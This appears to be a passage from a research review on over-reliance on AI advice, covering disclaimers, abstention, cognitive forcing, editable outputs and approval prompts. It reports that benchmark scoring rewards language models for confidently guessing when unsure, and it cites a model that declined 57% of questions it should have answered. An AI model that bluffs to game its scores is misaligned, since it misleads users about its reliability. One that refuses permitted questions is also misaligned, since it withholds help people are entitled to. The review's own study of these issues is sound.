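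Ventura and colleagues gave their notice once, before the task began. They divided the 418 people who judged predictions about skin lesions into five groups. One group saw no examples. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. The last group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

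This group scored higher on a check of the information in the notice, but the notice's effect on trust was inconsistent. The group's calibration differed significantly from that of people who saw no examples in three of six analyses of trust in individual predictions, and in four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. It made no difference whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples.

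The set of 15 lesions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about another 3%. Participants only rated predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the notice would have led anyone to check a lesion with a doctor or stop using the tool.

These two experiments differ in many ways, but timing is a likely reason for their different results. When people had to decide, Behzad and colleagues' figures showed them which predictions to doubt. A general statement about blurred photos leaves the user to work out whether her own photo is blurred enough to matter.

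### Standing disclaimers

A standing disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Behzad and colleagues tested a similar but more informative message than most disclaimers, telling one group before they started that the AI was right 80% of the time. This raised the odds that people followed the AI by about 31%. The odds rose about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right, though the increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance. The message didn't significantly improve people's decisions.

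A disclaimer might teach little to people who know that chatbots make mistakes, and 89.5% of F-Secure's respondents already felt that the work of checking fell on them. Disclaimers could still help with tasks where users don't expect errors. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which warnings helped people rate false answers as less accurate. A warning that only lowers trust could also put some people off using the tool, a concern that *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* raised about health chatbots.

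### When the AI withholds an answer

Abstention, where an AI is designed to withhold an answer in some cases, goes further than a hedge because it gives the user no answer to accept. One argument for it is that an answer can remove a person's own doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered questions and could decline any of them, and some could consult an AI. Those with AI advice declined less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. An AI that abstained might leave them appropriately doubtful.

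Developers of AI systems that can abstain often assume that when the system does so, people will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine simulated patients, based on real cases, who were hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient.

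The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. For three of these six, at least one score was wrong or otherwise marked for withholding. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced the scores marked for withholding with the message "the model defers to you". This group first had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

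These are the results for the decisions where the AI's score was one of those marked for withholding:

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores stopped clinicians from giving the extra unneeded treatments that wrong scores had led them to give, but they still missed as many needed treatments as the clinicians who saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the AI hadn't found the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that, and that the scores still shown for the patient's other possible conditions may have drawn attention away from the condition without a score.

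For acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one. Most of the increase in missed treatments came from clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool. Their rate rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points for those who had used one. The clinicians who had used one were also older and included more physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference between the two increases was significant.

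The design has two weaknesses. Every clinician treated patients without AI first, and no group treated all nine patients without AI for comparison, so tiredness could explain some of the later errors. The researchers also used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, including a few correct ones (about 11%) for realism. A real system wouldn't know the diagnoses and would probably choose less well.

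The experiment measured how hard clinicians found the cases, though it didn't let them abandon the AI. On a four-point scale, the average difficulty was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all the scores and 1.27 with some withheld. These differences are small and in the opposite direction from the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, in which self-rated experts reported less burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice.

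### Should chatbots say "I don't know" more often?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that chatbots bluff because their makers reward bluffing, and compares them to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of the ten influential tests the researchers examined, nine scored this way, and the tenth could give "I don't know" a lower mark than a decent answer with errors.

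Their proposal is to tell the model in each question how sure it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p expects a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 points at t = 0.9.

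Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions without guessing. Model A outputs "I don't know" for the other 30. Model B guesses and gets 6 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 70 | 4 |

When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model that guesses confidently when unsure scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know, so a company that wants to top the rankings has reason to train its models to guess.

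The right value of t depends on the user. If the paralegal accepts summaries unchecked, a right one saves her 60 minutes, and a wrong one takes 300 minutes of her time, 240 more than writing it herself. An error therefore loses her four times as much time as a right answer saves, which corresponds to t = 0.8. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties can't practically match the harm to each user, but argue that stating some threshold is better than leaving it unstated.

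However, models may not follow a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested openly available models and notes that mentioning "I don't know" as a possible reply can make a model use it more, so a rise in abstentions doesn't show that the model is weighing its chance of being right. The paper also applied the threshold outside the model, to an adjusted estimate of the model's chance of being right. This did clearly better than relying on the instructions at t = 0.5, but the advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. The adjustment also used the answers to the test questions, which a chatbot wouldn't have in ordinary use.

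Other critics object that honest chatbots would lose their users. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in 2025 that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions.

### Do people desert an AI that declines to answer?

Nahar and colleagues come closest to testing this. In February 2026 they showed 599 US adults 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Half of the answers given were right, and half were false answers that the researchers had prompted the models to write. The AI declined to answer zero, two or four questions, depending on the group. When it declined, some groups saw only a statement that it could not answer, while others also saw a reason, such as conflicting information.

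Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with right answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.91 when there were two refusals. When there were four, it raised the score only to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance.

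The average over all 18 replies was 3.38 for the AI that never declined and 3.21 for the one that declined twice and gave reasons. This small loss would grow with more refusals. If people's satisfaction with answers stayed the same, an AI that declined 30% of questions without a reason would score about 2.7. One that replaced every false answer with a refusal would score about 2.5, so the AI that was wrong half the time would score higher than the one that was never wrong. Companies that train models on users' ratings could therefore reward bluffing even if every test used Kalai and colleagues' scoring.

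The AI's refusals also didn't make its other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people didn't take refusals as a sign of caution. But participants had no reason to see them that way, because exactly half of the answers were false however often the AI declined. If an AI declined mostly when it would have been wrong, the answers it did give would be more accurate, and people might notice this over time.

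The experiment has other limits as a test of whether people stop using a tool. Participants hadn't chosen the questions, lost nothing by believing a false answer and never learned which answers were false. People can also dislike a refusal and keep using the tool, just as someone annoyed that a pharmacist won't recommend a drug might still go back to that pharmacist. Participants did rate the AI as a whole, including whether they intended to use it in future, and those with a stronger wish for definite answers gave lower ratings to the AIs that refused.

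When AVA opened in May 2025 with a library of about 50 reports, it declined 40–70% of questions. It was designed to decline when the reports supported too few of the claims in its draft answer, or when the reports disagreed. When it declined, it explained what was missing and suggested other ways to ask. On 9 July, the World Bank expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and the share of declined questions fell below 10%.

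Over the whole period, 26.6% of users returned for a second session, which Karnatak and colleagues describe as comparable to or better than the norm for productivity apps. In the final survey, 24% of AVA's users said they had used another AI service in the past week, compared with 80% of people still waiting for access. So some people kept using a tool that often declined to answer, at least early on. In interviews, users said they learned from refusals what AVA did and didn't cover.

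A better test would compare the return rates of people who joined before and after 9 July, although the larger library also made AVA more useful in other ways. People may also be more forgiving of a specialised tool. A policy analyst can understand why a library of World Bank reports has nothing on her question, but someone who asks ChatGPT about her rash may not see why it can't answer.

People who leave because of refusals are hard to classify, because they haven't seen the AI give a wrong answer, but it didn't do what they asked. Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether they saw refusals as a sign of failure, along with five similar questions, and the average answer was 3.12 out of 5, near the middle of the scale. Researchers who study preemptive abandonment should record refusals separately from errors, because a refusal can protect the user from a wrong answer.

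### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under later versions, models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

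The Model Spec also discourages excessive hedging and disclaimers, and Anthropic's constitution treats adding unnecessary caveats, or refusing because of unlikely harms, as a failure to be helpful. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers but declined 57% of the questions it should have answered.

OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but participants in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred the wrong answer. A company that follows such a ranking may therefore get lower ratings from users, at least until they find out which answers were wrong.

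## Interfaces that ask something of the user

Users can ignore a hedge or a link, but other designs require them to act, for example by answering the question themselves, requesting the AI's advice, editing its output or confirming a step before continuing. A good design of this kind would lead people to check more and accept fewer wrong answers without driving them away from a useful tool.

### Thinking before accepting an answer

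Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think for themselves before or while they see the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid jumping to conclusions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

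The researchers tested three forcing steps:

- **Answer first:** participants chose a replacement alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice.
- **Delayed advice:** participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- **Advice on request:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, and some had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates:

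| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system frequently (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much better without it. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that people with a forcing step were right on about 67% of the rest, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. People with a forcing step probably rejected some good advice along with the bad.

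Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked the more protective designs less. Their evidence is mainly a correlation. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong trusted it less and were less keen to use the system often. But people who go along with an AI may like it more, whatever the design. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the difference in average ratings between forcing and non-forcing designs was small enough to be due to chance. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance.

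Advice-taking experiments also have people answer before they see the advice as standard procedure, so many of the results in earlier sections come from people who had already gone through a forcing step. People may accept wrong answers more often at home, where a chatbot answers straight away.

The same step makes little sense for long tasks. The paralegal would have to spend 60 minutes writing her own summary before she saw the AI's, so she would save no time. For work like hers, designers can instead have the tool ask questions about the AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Participants reviewed plans and drafts GPT-4o had produced for five work tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers had planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify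 the assumptions behind the AI's plan, one had to say how the result would change if a step were different, one did both, and one got no questions.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest wrong drafts, and the group that answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who got no questions. The questions didn't significantly change how demanding people found the work.

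The paper also reports an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, but the result is hard to interpret. In this analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft accurately. Yet the paper describes this as consistent with the simple comparison, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. The analysis may have counted wrong judgments instead of right ones, which would mean the assumption questions improved accuracy rather than reduced it.

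Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, but those who answered them accepted the most wrong drafts. A company that chose between the two designs by asking its users would probably pick the worse one. The study's four research questions did not cover whether people would keep using the tool.

### Letting people change the output

Forcing steps make a tool less convenient, whereas letting people edit its output gives them more control. Nobody could edit the model's forecasts in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's admissions experiments. Their 2016 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can. It asked 288 people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then chose once, in advance, whether to use the model or their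 own forecasts, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy.

Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
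|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

People were almost as likely to use the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10. In both experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, they were also more satisfied, thought better of the model, and were more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. That last result is the closest these experiments come to measuring continued use.

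But people can adjust a forecast without checking it. A change of 2 percentiles can remove very little of an average error of 17.5. Participants also had only their own impressions of each student to compare the forecasts with. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse, but argue that allowing adjustments is worthwhile if it gets people to use a better forecast.

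People could also become more willing to use a model if they understood how it worked. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared this with letting people adjust the model's predictions. In the study, 280 people forecast hourly bike rentals from the weather and time of day, and were offered a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. Among participants who had to choose whether to use it, 73.9% did so if they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51.1% if they couldn't. Of those who saw graphs of how each factor affected the predictions, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants saw the graphs only once, before choosing, so explanations attached to each prediction might have had more effect.

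In the experiment, the average error was 128 bikes for people who couldn't adjust the model's predictions, 110 for those who could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 for those who saw every prediction and could change it freely. All three groups did worse than the model would have done alone, though 68 people beat it, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that seeing the predictions lets people find and correct the model's shortcomings. But of the 165 people who could change the predictions, at most about two in five improved on the model. Small random changes would also improve on it nearly half the time, so this isn't good evidence that people were spotting errors.

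The paralegal can change anything in an AI's summary. If she rewrites two sentences in her own style, she may feel that she has reviewed it even though she never opened the contract. Being able to edit may keep her using the tool, which is good if the tool is reliable enough. Both forecasting models were more accurate than most participants, but with a worse model, the same freedom might have led people to use it when they should have avoided it.

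### Help that nobody asked for

One argument for giving advice only on request is that people may resist advice they didn't ask for, especially if it contradicts them. Yet many tools now offer help unprompted. Gmail completes sentences as people type, and Microsoft 365 Copilot suggests edits. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time US workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Each participant read that help came either from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor, and that they had either asked for it or received a message offering it. They then rated how far the help threatened their sense of being competent, how willing they were to accept it, and how likely they were to use it in future. Higher numbers mean more of each:

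| | Threat | Willingness to accept | Future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80 |
| Colleague, not asked | 2.83 | 5.46 | 73 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66 |
| ChatGPT, not asked | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57 |

People found unrequested help from ChatGPT more threatening than help they had asked for, and they were less inclined to accept it or use it again. But threat seems to explain only about 2 points of the 9-point drop in future use. Unrequested help from ChatGPT raised threat by a third of a point, and each extra point of threat went with a fall of about 6.5 points in future use. The rest of the drop could come from something simpler, such as dislike of interruptions.

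Harari and Amir then tested whether asking permission would solve the problem. In their second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI assistant built into PowerPoint. Some imagined asking it for help. Others imagined it either offering help and waiting for an answer or attaching a draft presentation without asking. Workers found both kinds of unrequested help more threatening than requested help, and waiting for permission made no significant difference.

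These participants predicted their reactions to an imagined situation, and Harari and Amir acknowledge that they can't say whether people would actually use the assistant less. The scenarios also contained no answers to check, so they can't show whether unrequested help affects checking or the number of wrong answers people accept. But they do suggest that someone could also abandon an assistant because its offers of help make her feel incompetent, even if it has never made a mistake.

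A pop-up asking whether she has checked an answer is also unrequested, and might annoy her for the same reason. Harari and Amir didn't test such reminders. They suggest letting users decide how much initiative an assistant takes, perhaps with different settings for routine tasks and for work that matters to their sense of self.

### Checkpoints, highlighted claims and approval prompts

Some tools build checking into the work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, an interface for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. It splits each answer into claims, highlights them, and shows matching claims and evidence from the papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out. They tested it with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each person did one task with PaperTrail and another with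 a more ordinary interface that showed the source text when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust and got a lower usability rating, but people kept about as much of the draft. The difference in clicks could be due to chance, and extra clicks might reflect confusion rather than checking. The amount of the draft people kept is also an ambiguous measure of reliance, because someone who checks every claim and finds them all right would keep the whole draft, as would someone who accepts it without reading it.

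The test conditions also discouraged checking. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and new questions took around 90 seconds to answer. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Over half of the participants mentioned the lack of time.

The team excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study. Some had finished each task in under ten minutes without interacting with the tool, and others said delays had kept them from engaging with the information. Excluding them makes sense in a test of whether highlighted claims help people who use them, but it also removed the people who had come closest to giving up on the tool.

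Features that help users check an AI's output don't always lower their trust in it. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust*, built an assistant for designers that showed its sources and included verification steps. The 20 practitioners who tried it trusted it more than existing AI tools, though higher trust scores alone don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

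Other systems make people stop at fixed points. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature-review system in which users must approve the search strategy, select which papers to include, and validate the final report. Of 63 people, 22 said they would trust the system's summaries and reports without further checking, 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a low rating. Some participants wanted more and clearer checkpoints. The study had no comparison group without checkpoints and didn't observe how carefully people used them.

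A user can in principle pass each checkpoint with one click, which shows only that she reached it. Islam and colleagues propose more demanding steps, such as opening a cited source or comparing particular claims with the evidence, at the stages where an error would do the most harm.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) offers a useful test of whether a step requires the user to check the AI's answer. Suppose someone claims that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial was in trained athletes. An AI correctly concludes that the evidence is insufficient. If an interface asks the user for her own verdict, she can copy the AI's. If it asks which change to the trial would alter the verdict, she has to notice that the trial studied the wrong people. The theory is about what people learn from checking, and its support so far comes from simulations rather than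 experiments. Even when users can't copy the answer, they can guess it or paste the question into another chatbot.

Approval prompts for AI agents mostly fail this test. Many agents ask for permission before running commands or editing files, but the user can approve without reading the request, and a long task may involve dozens of these prompts. Doctors who received more reminders acted on a smaller share of them. Ignoring a reminder leaves the patient's treatment as it was, but a user who clicks "approve" out of habit lets the agent act.

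An agent could instead ask the user to review its whole plan once. Ghosh and colleagues tested something similar, and their results suggest that the questions shown with the plan matter. But their participants could see the finished draft beside the plan, and nothing they accepted could delete a file or send an email.

### Friction and continued use

Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the problem all these designs face. If a checking step is too burdensome, people work around it or abandon the system, and if it is too light, they carry on as before. The researchers think PaperTrail erred towards being too burdensome.

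A compulsory check can backfire, as in the paralegal's case. Her tool is still right 85% of the time, and she averages 50 minutes per contract if she accepts its summaries unchecked. Suppose its maker now requires her to check every summary. If a check takes 15 minutes, the rule helps her, because the average falls to about 33 minutes. If a check takes 45 minutes, the average rises to about 63, and she would be faster writing the summary herself in 60. The rule would then prevent blind acceptance by making her stop using the tool, and each contract would take her 10 minutes longer than it did before the rule.

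People leaving can also make a design look better or worse than it is. Suppose 100 paralegals use this tool, and half of them check its summaries, catching 90% of the errors. The company adds a tedious confirmation step that changes nobody's checking habits but makes 30 people leave:

| | Remaining users | Wrong summaries accepted, per 100 produced |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new step | 100 | 8.3 |
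| After it, if 30 people who didn't check leave | 70 | 5.4 |
| After it, if 30 people who checked leave | 70 | 11.1 |

A company that looked only at its remaining users would think the step had reduced over-reliance in one case and increased it in the other. As with trust surveys, the company can avoid this mistake by including the people who left.

Few studies measure both over-reliance and continued use. Buçinca and colleagues recorded how often people followed wrong suggestions and how much they would like to use the system, but the second measure was a rating after a short task. The first two adjustable-forecast experiments measured accuracy and whether people chose the model, not whether they caught its errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* counts a person as under-relying if she doesn't use a language model and fails at a task that she could have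 done only with its help, which covers some people who leave. But a company's conversation logs can't show what happened to her after she stopped using the model.

A better experiment would give people a tool with or without a forcing step for several weeks and let them stop using the tool at any time. Researchers would measure the mistakes and working time of everyone in each group. The forcing step would be a success only if the group that had it did better overall, counting the people who had gone back to working by hand.
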